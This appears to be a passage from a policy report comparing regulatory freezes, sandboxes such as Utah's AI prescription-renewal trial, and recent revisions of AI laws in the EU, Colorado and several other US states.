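Even during the learning period, the FAA has always been able to restrict a design feature or operating practice that has caused a death or serious injury on a commercial human spaceflight, or that contributed to an unplanned event that posed a high risk of either. When it issues such a rule, the FAA must describe the event that justifies the rule. It can also suspend a company's license after a serious injury if more flights are likely to cause further serious injuries.

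Only one accident had met these conditions by May 2025. In 2014 Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo crashed on a test flight, killing one crew member and injuring another. The crash allowed the FAA to issue new rules but did not require it to, and the agency issued none. The Congressional Research Service points out that the National Transportation Safety Board, which led the investigation, had not recommended any. The FAA may therefore have been right not to act, and the case does not show whether it would issue new rules if investigators recommended them.

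The trigger is also narrow. A rule can address only the feature or practice involved in the event, so one crash would not let the FAA write general safety standards. This ties each rule to evidence, but regulators can fix only one fault at a time.

A trigger that depends on accidents can also be slow to take effect in an industry with few flights. Suppose every flight had a 1-in-270 chance of killing the crew, the highest risk NASA accepts in the design of commercial vehicles for its astronauts. That is about 370 fatal accidents per 100,000 flights, whereas US airlines had fewer than 0.15 accidents of any kind per 100,000 scheduled flights in 2023. Even with a risk that high, the chance of a fatal accident in 51 flights would be only about 17 percent.

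Near misses should be more common, so it helps that the trigger includes them. But regulators have to find out about them, and companies may be reluctant to share data on mishaps for fear of helping competitors.

### What the reviews advised

When Congress extended the learning period in November 2015, it also required the FAA to propose ways to measure whether the industry was ready for regulation and to report regularly on the industry's progress toward voluntary safety standards. An independent organization then had to assess whether the industry and the government were ready.

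The FAA delivered its readiness indicators in October 2017, more than a year late. They included the number of companies, the reasons people were flying and the industry's safety record, but the agency did not say what level of any of them would count as ready.

The RAND Corporation, a research organization, conducted the independent review. In *Assessing the Readiness for Human Commercial Spaceflight Safety Regulations*, Ligor, Miller and colleagues (2023) found that many of the indicators were too vague to measure and that companies treated much of the relevant data as proprietary. The people they interviewed struggled to name a clear point at which the freeze should end. Most thought some parts of the industry might be ready for some rules while others were not.

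Ligor and colleagues nevertheless recommended that Congress let the freeze expire and give the FAA more resources. They did not recommend any particular safety rules or a date for introducing them. Ending a freeze only restores an agency's choice about whether to regulate.

The FAA agreed in September 2023 that it and the industry were ready for regulation. One argument for waiting had been that companies would first develop voluntary standards that regulators could build on. The FAA found that progress on these standards was slower than expected, and suggested that the lack of regulation might be part of the reason. RAND found no sign that the freeze had helped.

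The spaceflight operators on the FAA's industry advisory committee disagreed, unanimously calling the learning period crucial. A SpaceX executive argued that premature rules could lock in early technology and prevent safety improvements, which is a reasonable concern given what happened to nuclear reactor designs. The committee said the industry would not be ready until flights were routine and frequent, which "could take decades." Without an agreed measure of readiness, the companies could always ask for more time, like the project managers Adner and Levinthal describe.

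Congress sided with the companies, extending the freeze four more times between December 2023 and December 2024. The last extension, which SpaceNews reported had been a priority for the industry, imposed no new reporting requirements. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026) says that in April 2025 a separate committee of industry representatives and experts, which the FAA had set up to advise on possible rules, found no "urgent need for a new safety framework." It also says that the FAA closed its long-standing advisory committee the same year, so the agency no longer has a formal body for gathering the industry's advice.

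Even if the freeze ended on time, new rules would take years. In 2023 the FAA estimated that it would need about five years from setting up the expert committee to publishing a final rule. The committee's work took two of those years. If the remaining steps took three years and began only in January 2028, the rules would arrive in about 2031. That would be about 26 years after Congress adopted the freeze, which was originally set to last eight years.

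### How the two freezes compare

| | Internet taxes | Human spaceflight |
|---|---|---|
| Whose powers Congress limited | States and local governments | A federal agency |
| Scope | New taxes on internet access, and unequal or duplicate taxes on online sales | Most safety rules for people aboard during launch and reentry |
| Trigger | None | Death, serious injury or a high-risk event |
| Duty to gather evidence | An advisory commission in 1998 and a study ordered in 2004 | Regular reports and an independent review ordered in 2015 |
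| Default at expiry | States may introduce taxes | The FAA may propose rules |
| Who gained from renewal | Internet providers and their customers | Spaceflight companies |

The spaceflight freeze was better designed for learning, but that did not make Congress more likely to let it expire. In both cases, the people who gained from renewal had good reason to ask for it. State governments at least had the National Governors Association to argue for their taxing powers, while future space passengers had no comparable group to represent them.

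Congress also finds it easier to change a date than to agree on a policy. A short extension fits into a large bill that has to pass for other reasons. The May 2024 extension of the learning period was one section of a 1,083-page aviation law. Winter and Bullock worried that a gridlocked Congress would never repeal a freeze early. These cases suggest that such a Congress may also extend a freeze that would expire if it did nothing. Two cases can't show how often this happens, especially since people tend to cite them because the freezes lasted. But a legislator who votes for a temporary freeze on AI rules should consider whether it would still be acceptable if it lasted two or three times as long as planned.

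### How far they resemble AI

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets and limited government, has done the most to present these laws as models for AI. The institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back* reports that he suggested an AI moratorium in 2024, drawing on the tax act. His 2025 testimony to Congress, *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, cited both laws as evidence that Congress can use a freeze to protect interstate commerce and promote innovation.

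In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) would prefer Congress to override state AI rules that obstruct interstate commerce. Because Congress may not be able to agree on a national framework, he offers an alternative, a temporary freeze on certain new federal, state and local rules. The freeze would give companies room to experiment, which he thinks matters most for small firms that can't afford to comply with many different state laws. He counts more than 900 AI bills introduced across the country in the first three months of 2025.

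He also credits the light regulation of the 1990s with helping to create a digital economy worth $2.6 trillion, or 10 percent of US output, by 2022. This is weak evidence for a freeze, because the tax act was only one of several policies, and saving people a few dollars a month on internet access probably explains very little of that growth.

The comparison works better for the ban on discriminatory taxes, which left states free to tax online sales as long as they treated them like other sales. Thierer says states could likewise pass technology-neutral laws under an AI freeze, provided the laws did not interfere with interstate commerce in AI. A state could then punish fraud whether or not the fraudster used AI. But equal treatment is much easier to define for a tax rate than for a safety rule. For example, a requirement to test a model for dangerous abilities before release has no obvious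 equivalent for products that don't use AI.

In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, Alvarez (2025) rejects the comparison with the tax act. She argues that the act covered one well-defined activity, with clear guidelines and an expiry date. The AI moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have reached into employment, health care, housing and elections. Its definitions could have covered almost any computational tool, and it offered no federal protections to replace the state laws it would have blocked.

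Her point about scope is persuasive, and the history of the tax act strengthens it. Congress had to revise the definition of "internet access" within six years because states disagreed about whether it included DSL. A definition of AI would probably need revising sooner. Her point about the expiry date is less convincing because Congress eventually removed the date.

The tax act also offered no federal protections in return, but they were less necessary because a mistake would mainly cost states revenue. A state that regained its power to tax could start collecting again, whereas later AI rules could not undo an injury that had already happened.

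The spaceflight law is a closer parallel to AI because it concerns physical safety, but space passengers know the risk and accept it in writing. Many people whom AI might harm, such as job applicants rejected by a faulty screening system or victims of a cyberattack, never chose to use it. An AI freeze that followed the spaceflight law closely would block only rules that protect informed, consenting users from risks to themselves, and governments would keep all their powers to protect everyone else.

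## What regulatory sandboxes have taught regulators

Spaceflight regulators learned little during their freeze, partly because companies kept much of their data private. In a regulatory sandbox, by contrast, a company gets temporary relief from some rules and has to report what happens. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial companies, started the first one in 2015. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) counts 73 sandboxes in 57 countries by 2021.

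### How a sandbox works

Utah's trial with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions, illustrates the usual steps. The terms are in the state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 even though it is titled a draft.

A company first applies, explaining what it wants to test and how it will protect users. Doctronic proposed having its system question patients about their symptoms and other medicines, then renew routine prescriptions. Several medical professionals reviewed the plan and suggested safeguards, many of which Utah adopted, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

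The regulator then grants a waiver. Utah's licensing division agreed not to enforce certain licensing and telehealth rules against Doctronic's AI system as long as the company kept to the agreement. Patients can still sue. Federal law doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, and Utah can't waive it, but the US Food and Drug Administration has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

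Under the waiver, the system may renew only medicines on an approved list, for up to 90 days at a time, and may not start a new treatment or handle controlled substances. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor checks every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. After that, doctors review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

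Doctronic must send the state a monthly report on how many renewals the system approved and refused, how often doctors agreed with it, and what users complained about. It must also report any harm to a patient that it learns of. The agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. Either Doctronic or the AI office can end it at any time, and a final report is due within 30 days of the end.

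Other sandboxes rely more on guidance than on waivers. In the FCA's sandbox, a company tests its product on a limited number of customers for about six months under a restricted authorization, and a case officer helps it understand the rules. The company then submits a final report and often applies for permanent authorization. Doctronic has no equivalent permission to apply for, so once its waiver ends, its system can't renew prescriptions by itself unless Utah changes the law.

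### Whether companies benefit

*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) is the strongest quantitative study of a sandbox. It used PitchBook, a database of investment deals, to examine how much capital British financial technology companies raised between 2014 and mid-2019. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had accepted 118 companies into its sandbox in five groups, and 56 remained in the study after the researchers removed large firms and those with incomplete data.

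Two comparisons suggest that entering the sandbox increased the capital a company raised by about 15 percent. The first compared companies that had already entered with companies that would enter later. The second compared 54 sandbox companies with 158 that never entered but were similar in age, industry, location, business status and the sex of the chief executive. The chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by about 3 percentage points, from an average of 6.1 percent. Most of the gain came soon after entry, and it faded within about two years.

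The main reason to doubt this result is that the FCA chooses companies it considers innovative, and investors might have backed those companies anyway. Matching on age and location doesn't account for differences in product quality. The comparison between earlier and later entrants is more convincing because the FCA chose all of them, and the early entrants had not been raising more money beforehand. But it would still be misleading if companies tended to apply when they were about to look for investors.

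The 15 percent figure is less reliable than the rise in the chance of raising money. Companies raised nothing in most quarters, so the researchers added one to every amount before taking logarithms. With so many zeros, the size of the estimate depends on the units used for the amounts.

In a later version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), Cornelli and colleagues also found that sandbox companies were more likely to survive and to obtain patents. They think that acceptance reassures investors and that the case officer lowers the cost of dealing with the rules. The earlier version supports this, since it found that small, young companies gained most and that companies whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less.

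Hellmann and colleagues studied the same sandbox and found no such gain. In their sample, sandbox companies were larger and more likely to raise capital than similar outsiders, but they did no better after entering than before. This suggests that the FCA mainly picked companies that were already stronger. The benefit appeared in the wider industry, where more start-ups formed and more of them raised money in the year after a company entered the sandbox.

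The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Hellmann and colleagues based their main fundraising comparison on only 38 sandbox companies and 38 similar companies outside the sandbox. They estimate that entering the sandbox lowered a company's chance of raising money in a given quarter by 1.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Their result therefore doesn't rule out the 3-point gain that Cornelli and colleagues found.

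### Whether regulators learn enough to change a rule

Neither study measures whether the regulator learned anything. A company may raise more money because a case officer helped it comply with existing rules, even if those rules don't change. Cornelli and colleagues note that a sandbox lets regulators spot new risks and adapt their rules quickly, but they test only the effects on companies.

Documented rule changes are much harder to find than funding gains. Hellmann and colleagues mention that the FCA allowed Britain's first regulated equity crowdfunding platform, which sells small stakes in start-ups online, to have investors certify themselves through tutorials and quizzes. Later platforms could expect the same treatment. This was a useful change in how the regulator applied a rule, but Hellmann and colleagues don't trace it to a sandbox trial.

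Utah has a more direct route from research to legislation. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024) describes how, within its first year, the office chose its first research agenda, surveyed licensed professionals, held panels and focus groups, and began drafting legislation. But none of those methods requires a waiver, so a state could copy them without running a sandbox.

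Doctronic's agreement lists sensible measures, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but like the FAA's readiness indicators for spaceflight, none of them has a pass mark. If doctors agree with 97 percent of renewals, supporters and critics can still dispute whether that is good enough.

### AI sandboxes in Utah, Texas, Europe and Congress

Utah created its AI office in 2024. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* reports that, before Doctronic, the office made agreements with ElizaChat, for a mental health app that schools can offer teenagers, and with Dentacor, for help diagnosing dental conditions. The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), as amended in 2026, requires the office to audit participants regularly. Each year the office must also report its findings to a legislative committee and recommend legislation, though legislators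 don't have to act on the recommendations.

The Doctronic trial caused a dispute about who should judge the evidence. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter urging the state to suspend the trial immediately. They had learned of it only after the system went live, and argued that every refill requires a clinical decision about doses, side effects and whether the medicine still works. The Utah Department of Commerce refused to suspend the trial because doctors were still checking every renewal in advance, but it invited the board to review the data. The trial was then six months into its 12-month term and still in its first phase.

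In October 2026, Utah added three trials, which cover first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). These could eventually lead to AI systems providing care without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026). This time the state has brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026). Outside evaluation is an improvement because a company may never hear about a patient who ends up in hospital, and has little reason to look for such cases.

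Texas created its sandbox in a 2025 AI law that took effect in January 2026. The Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2025) lets a company test an AI system without a license for up to 36 months, and the state's Department of Information Resources can extend the test for "good cause". The law sets no limit on extensions. Companies report every quarter on performance, risk reduction and feedback from users, but the law doesn't specifically require them to report incidents. The department reports to the legislature each year and recommends changes to the law.

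Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, either its own or one shared with other states, with an original deadline of August 2, 2026. These sandboxes offer supervised guidance more than exemption. The Act still applies, but authorities can't fine a company for breaking it if the company follows the agreed plan and their guidance in good faith. When a company finishes, the authority writes a report that the company can use as evidence of compliance. National authorities also send annual reports, including any recommendations for revising the Act, to the European Commission's AI Office and a board of member states. The Commission should take these reports into account where appropriate, but it can't rewrite most of the Act alone.

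In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, proposed a federal version, the SANDBOX Act. By May 2026 it had gone no further than a Senate committee, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2750* (2025). The bill, reproduced in AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), would let companies ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for relief from federal agencies' rules. A waiver would last two years and could be renewed up to four times, for two years each, for a maximum of ten years. The program would end 12 years after it began.

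Of the four programs, this one most strongly links its results to changes in the law. Companies would have to report any harm to consumers within 72 hours, and submit broader reports near the start, middle and end of the first waiver. Each year, the office's director would send Congress a report and a list of rules to repeal or amend because companies had operated safely without them. Congress could vote on the list under a fast-track procedure that limits debate.

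But the bill would require the director to explain why every rule that companies had asked to have waived should be repealed or amended, even if an agency had refused the waiver. It has no similar procedure for proposing new rules when a trial reveals a new danger.

| Program | Longest waiver | Who receives the company's reports | How results can change the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | 3 years | State AI office | Recommendations to a legislative committee |
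| Texas | 3 years, then extensions without a set limit | Department of Information Resources | Recommendations to the legislature |
| EU | No general waiver | National authority | Recommendations to EU bodies |
| SANDBOX Act (proposed) | 10 years | White House science office and the relevant agencies | Fast-track vote in Congress |

### Favored companies and waivers that never end

A sandbox can give its participants an advantage over their competitors. Cornelli and colleagues cite a Financial Times article that warned of unfair competition between start-ups inside and outside a sandbox. Their own results make this concern more serious, because they suggest that investors treat acceptance as a sign of quality. Utah states that its agreements are not endorsements and restricts how companies advertise them, but investors may still see them that way. Cornelli and colleagues also cite Hester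 Peirce, a US securities commissioner, who worried that regulators running a sandbox might become gatekeepers and slow innovation.

Hellmann and colleagues found that a sandbox can also benefit competitors of the companies in it. This is more likely if the regulator publishes what it learned and offers the same terms to others. Part of the SANDBOX Act would extend terms in this way, by letting any company apply to use a waiver that the director obtains on the government's own initiative.

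Repeated extensions may also make a waiver permanent, a risk already seen with the spaceflight freeze. Doctronic's agreement in Utah allowed one extension, but the state's legislature has since amended the law, in 2026, to allow two. Under the SANDBOX Act, the director would have to renew a waiver unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken its agreement and failed to correct the problem.

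A waiver's expiry provides some protection because, unlike the end of a freeze, it brings the old rule back immediately, even if the legislature is gridlocked. The protection is weaker if officials can renew the waiver themselves, or if thousands of patients have come to rely on the service it allows.

Officials' power to stop a trial early also matters. Utah can end an agreement at any time for any reason. The SANDBOX Act would let the director revoke a waiver only if the company had broken its written agreement, usually after giving it 30 days to fix the violation. So a waiver might continue until renewal even if the product caused unexpected harm, as long as the company had followed every term.

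Supporters say such criticism treats temporary relief as if it were immunity. Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight* quotes Cruz as saying that a sandbox "is not a free pass", and his bill preserves consumers' existing rights to sue. An advocacy group quoted in the same article objects that a waiver would be granted automatically if an agency missed a 90-day deadline, and that the White House office could overrule an agency that refused one. The bill's text largely supports the group's description, although an agency could ask for 30 more days. An understaffed agency could therefore have its own rule waived without having judged the application.

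### What a small trial can't reveal

The most serious limitation is statistical. Suppose that each use of an AI system has the same chance p of causing a severe incident, and that one use doesn't affect another. The chance of seeing no incidents in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean trial, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

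After 1,000 uses without an incident, the 95 percent upper bound on the incident rate is about 3 in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, but the trial is too small to show that.

| Uses without an incident | 95% upper bound on the rate | Incidents per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12 in 1,000 | 12,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

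Doctronic's first phase covers 250 patients. If each had one renewal and none came to serious harm, the state still couldn't rule out a serious harm rate of about 1 patient in 80. This calculation assumes that someone would notice every incident and that the system stays the same. Doctronic proposes to update the system regularly and train it on clinical outcomes, so the evidence from the first phase may be partly out of date.

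Regulators can measure something more common than severe harm, such as how often doctors disagree with the system. If doctors disagreed on 10 of the first 250 renewals, the true rate of disagreement would probably be between 2 and 7 percent, which is precise enough to act on. Doctors also make mistakes, so the fair comparison is with ordinary care. A regulator can also expand a trial in stages, as Utah plans to, and keep collecting reports after it ends.

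These replies work well for errors that a doctor can recognize from a single case. They work less well for harms that depend on scale, such as a flaw that affects every patient with a rare combination of medicines, or on malicious users, who are unlikely to sign up for a supervised trial. A clean trial record is weak evidence for repealing a rule against such harms. If a system caused a disaster once in every 10,000 uses, about 90 percent of 1,000-use trials would finish without one.

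## How AI obligations have been revised so far

The European Union, Colorado and New York have all revised major AI laws since 2024. They usually changed or postponed a duty before anyone had to comply with it, so they had no record of how well it worked. Scheduled reviews have played only a small part in these revisions so far. Missing technical standards, complaints about cost, lawsuits and political pressure have mattered more.

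### Reviews and powers in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its duties start in stages. Some of the most demanding apply to "high-risk" systems, which include stand-alone systems for sensitive purposes, such as screening job applicants, and safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. The original dates below come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Act* and the Act's general start date. The new dates come from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026.

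| Duties | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| First set of prohibited practices | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose AI models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The European Commission, the EU's executive, must review the Act on a fixed schedule, set out in the European Commission's *Article 112*:

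- Every year, it assesses whether to change the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses.
- By August 2, 2028, and every four years after that, it evaluates whether to add new areas of high-risk use, extend the transparency duties or improve supervision.
- By August 2, 2029, and every four years after that, it reports on the whole Act.
- By August 2, 2031, it assesses how well authorities have enforced the Act.

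The Commission must propose amendments "if necessary". The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then decide whether to adopt them. Because these are review clauses, the rules stay in force if nobody acts.

The Commission can also change some details through a "delegated act". For example, it can add a high-risk use if the use falls within one of eight listed areas and is at least as risky as those already on the list. Adding a prohibited practice requires new legislation. A delegated act takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, which either can extend to six. The Commission holds these powers for five years at a time, and they renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. A deadlock therefore leaves the powers in place, whereas under a sunset clause it would let them expire.

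The first annual review appeared on May 20, 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) drew on consultations with national governments, 547 responses from companies and other groups, and 3,791 AI incidents from an OECD database. Almost half the incidents fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. About 30 percent seemed relevant enough to examine in detail.

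The review mostly concluded that it was too early to judge. The prohibitions had applied since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them had not taken effect, and the high-risk duties had not begun. The incident data also had serious gaps. The database relies mainly on media reports, its summaries were often too short to classify an incident, and the Commission stopped collecting data at the end of May 2025, almost a year before it published the review.

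A lack of experience with existing rules can delay a decision to change them, as happened with therapy chatbots. One government asked whether the Act should treat self-help chatbots as high-risk. The European Commission found that most of them fit none of the listed high-risk uses, but it wanted to see how existing provisions worked in practice before considering an amendment. Two months later the EU postponed the high-risk duties, which will also delay part of that experience.

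### The computation threshold

Developers of general-purpose models have extra duties if a model poses "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission must change this threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can also designate a model trained with less computation, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

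By April 2026, experts and several governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The threshold dated from 2023, and observers expected tens of models to exceed it within months. The Commission had made reviewing it a priority for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but had not committed to changing it. The text in force on July 27, 2026, still had the original number.

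The EU gave the Commission the kind of updating power that Winter and Bullock recommend, but the computation threshold went unchanged for the Act's first two years. The Commission may have had good reasons to hesitate, since raising the threshold would free some developers from the presumption just as enforcement was about to begin, and frequent changes would make it hard for companies to plan. But the power to revise a rule quickly doesn't help much if nobody has a deadline for deciding whether to use it.

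### The Digital Omnibus

The largest revision of the Act so far began outside this review schedule, when the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the high-risk duties as part of a wider program to simplify EU rules. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) explained that technical standards were not ready and that many countries had not yet appointed the authorities that would supervise companies. Standards turn general requirements, such as accuracy or human oversight, into specific steps a company can follow. The Commission argued that compliance without them would cost much more than necessary.

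The proposal tied the start of the duties to the Commission confirming that enough standards or other guidance existed. Companies would then have six months to prepare stand-alone systems and 12 months for AI in regulated products. If the Commission never confirmed this, the duties would start anyway, on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Without these backstop dates, a lack of standards might have delayed the duties indefinitely.

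Parliament's committees rejected the conditional start in favor of fixed dates, according to Klarvo, a compliance vendor. The law that the European Parliament and Council adopted uses the two backstop dates as the start dates. The law entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), six days before the duties for stand-alone systems would have begun.

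A conditional start would have left companies not knowing when to be ready, and put the Commission under pressure over when to confirm that the standards were good enough. Fixed dates let everyone plan, but the duties can't start early even if the standards are finished sooner. If the standards are late again, the EU will face the same choice in 2027. The law requires the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time, but sets no consequence if it fails.

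The European Commission estimated that the whole package would save between €297 million and €433 million. It did not carry out a full impact assessment, because it considered the amendments "technical in nature" and saw no alternatives worth comparing. This justification is hard to accept, since Parliament and the Council found an alternative to the conditional start, and nobody published an estimate of the possible harm during the delay.

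The delay will also have lasting effects. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that launches a hiring tool in early 2027 can therefore keep selling new copies of the same design after December without meeting the new requirements. Under the original dates, it would have had to comply from the first sale.

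The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems but kept the dates for reviewing them. The evaluation due on August 2, 2028 will now follow eight months of experience with stand-alone high-risk systems instead of two years, and the duties for AI in regulated products start that same day. The report on the whole Act, due a year later, will draw on 20 months of evidence on stand-alone systems instead of 36. Both are likely to repeat, at least in part, the first review's conclusion that it is too early to judge.

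The package also weakened a duty that had applied since February 2025, which required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The Commission proposed giving this task to governments instead, but Parliament and the Council kept a weaker duty on companies. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's learning. The stated reasons were that one strict standard did not suit every company and that it burdened smaller ones. The European Commission says authorities could not enforce the original duty before August 2026. The EU therefore weakened it without learning what enforcement would have achieved.

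Legislators made one important rule stricter. The package bans AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also bans systems that lack reasonable safeguards against such use. The Commission's original proposal did not include this ban. Parliament and the Council justified it by citing the widespread use of "nudification" apps since the Act was adopted.

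The annual review had identified the same gap, but Parliament approved the ban less than four weeks after the review came out, so the review probably did not cause it. The law set the ban to start on December 2, 2026, about 18 months after the Commission's incident data ended. That is fairly quick for legislation, and it was possible because a suitable bill was already under consideration. A harm that becomes obvious when there is no such bill could take much longer to address.

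### Colorado's repeal and replacement

In May 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law. It covered high-risk systems that made, or were a substantial factor in, important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, insurance and health care. The law would have required developers and users of these systems to prevent "algorithmic discrimination".

Governor Jared Polis had doubts about Colorado's AI law from the beginning and asked for revisions before it took effect, according to the National Law Review (2026). Legislators then tried to amend it over two years and three sessions, according to Ballard Spahr's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). To give themselves more time, they moved its start date from February to June 30, 2026.

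Litigation added to the pressure on Colorado's AI law. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in federal court, and the US Justice Department also opposed it in court. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general said he would not enforce the law that summer while a replacement was on its way. It also mentions heavy criticism from industry and an executive order from President Trump against state AI laws.

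Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the state's AI Act on May 14, 2026, about six and a half weeks before the original law was due to start. The new law applies to automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions. Companies must document these tools, tell people about their use and respect certain consumer rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

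Colorado's legislature removed the general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. It also dropped the requirements to run risk-management programs and carry out impact assessments, according to Particle News' *Colorado Narrows AI Law and Shifts Oversight to Decision-Level Disclosure* (2026). But the new law is stricter in at least one respect, because unlike the law it replaced, it has no exemption for small businesses that use AI tools (Alston & Bird, 2026).

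The 2024 law never took effect, so it produced no evidence about whether its duties would reduce discrimination or how much they would cost. The state may also learn less from the replacement. An impact assessment describes how a system performs across many people, whereas a notice tells one person about one decision. An applicant could not tell from a notice that a hiring tool rejects qualified older applicants slightly more often than younger ones.

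The replacement is due to start on January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that xAI's pending lawsuit could delay it. The attorney general has until the same day to write the detailed rules. If he finishes at the last moment, companies' duties will begin before anyone has explained how to comply, which is the problem the EU gave as its reason for delay.

### California, New York and Illinois

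Three states have passed similar laws requiring frontier developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The laws differ more in how officials can update them.

California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year, starting by January 1, 2027, on whether to change definitions such as "frontier model", but the legislature doesn't have to act on the advice. New York gives a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to make rules, so officials there can adjust some details without a new law. Legislators in both states would still have to update an outdated definition in a statute.

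New York amended its act before any of its duties took effect, and the amended act is close to California's law. Illinois copied much of the same model in July 2026. The three states now have nearly identical definitions and requirements, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, and OpenAI has endorsed the shared framework as a de facto national standard.

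This similarity saves developers money, but it could make the laws harder to update. If California's experts recommend a new definition of a frontier model and only California adopts it, developers will have to work with two definitions. Each legislature therefore has a reason to wait for the others. But a change that works well in one state can spread quickly, because the other two can copy the wording.

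Illinois goes further than the other states by requiring independent audits. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but large developers don't need an auditor until 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later, according to Wilson Sonsini. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that this delay gives developers time to prepare. An auditor must receive all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, and report on whether the developer substantially complied with its safety framework.

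Delaying the audits, the most expensive duty, fits Pindyck's argument for acting in stages. However, the Illinois law also doesn't require large developers to publish their safety frameworks until January 1, 2028, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Illinois will therefore have little experience with that requirement when the audits begin, though it can learn from California, where a similar duty has applied since January 2026. The extra year also gives opponents time to seek a delay or repeal, as they did in Colorado.

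### Useful flexibility or untested rules

| Revision | Main cause | Did the duty already apply? |
|---|---|---|
| EU delay of high-risk duties | Missing standards and authorities, and the cost of complying without them | No |
| EU change to staff training | Reported burden on companies | Yes, but authorities could not yet enforce it |
| EU ban on sexual deepfake systems | Widespread harmful use | No, the duty was new |
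| Colorado's postponement | Lack of agreement on amendments | No |
| Colorado's replacement | Industry criticism, litigation and political pressure | No |

It is reasonable to see these revisions as useful flexibility, because the best time to correct a rule is before companies have spent money complying with it. When its standards were late, the EU adjusted the dates but kept the high-risk duties. Colorado's legislators replaced a law that the governor had doubted and a court had blocked, and the new bill had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

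These cases also suggest that legislatures act more readily than the record of Congress implies. The EU amended its AI Act in just over eight months. An approaching start date seems to prompt legislators to act much as an approaching expiry date does, because they know that companies will face new costs if they do nothing.

But a start date mainly puts pressure on legislators to help the companies that will bear those costs. The people a rule would protect can't yet point to anyone it has helped. Every revision in the table that relaxed or delayed a duty relied on evidence or complaints about the duty's cost, not on evidence that it failed to prevent harm. A company that expects such revisions may put off preparing and then cite its own lack of readiness as a reason for further delay. Companies that prepared for Colorado's original law on time probably wasted some of the money they spent.

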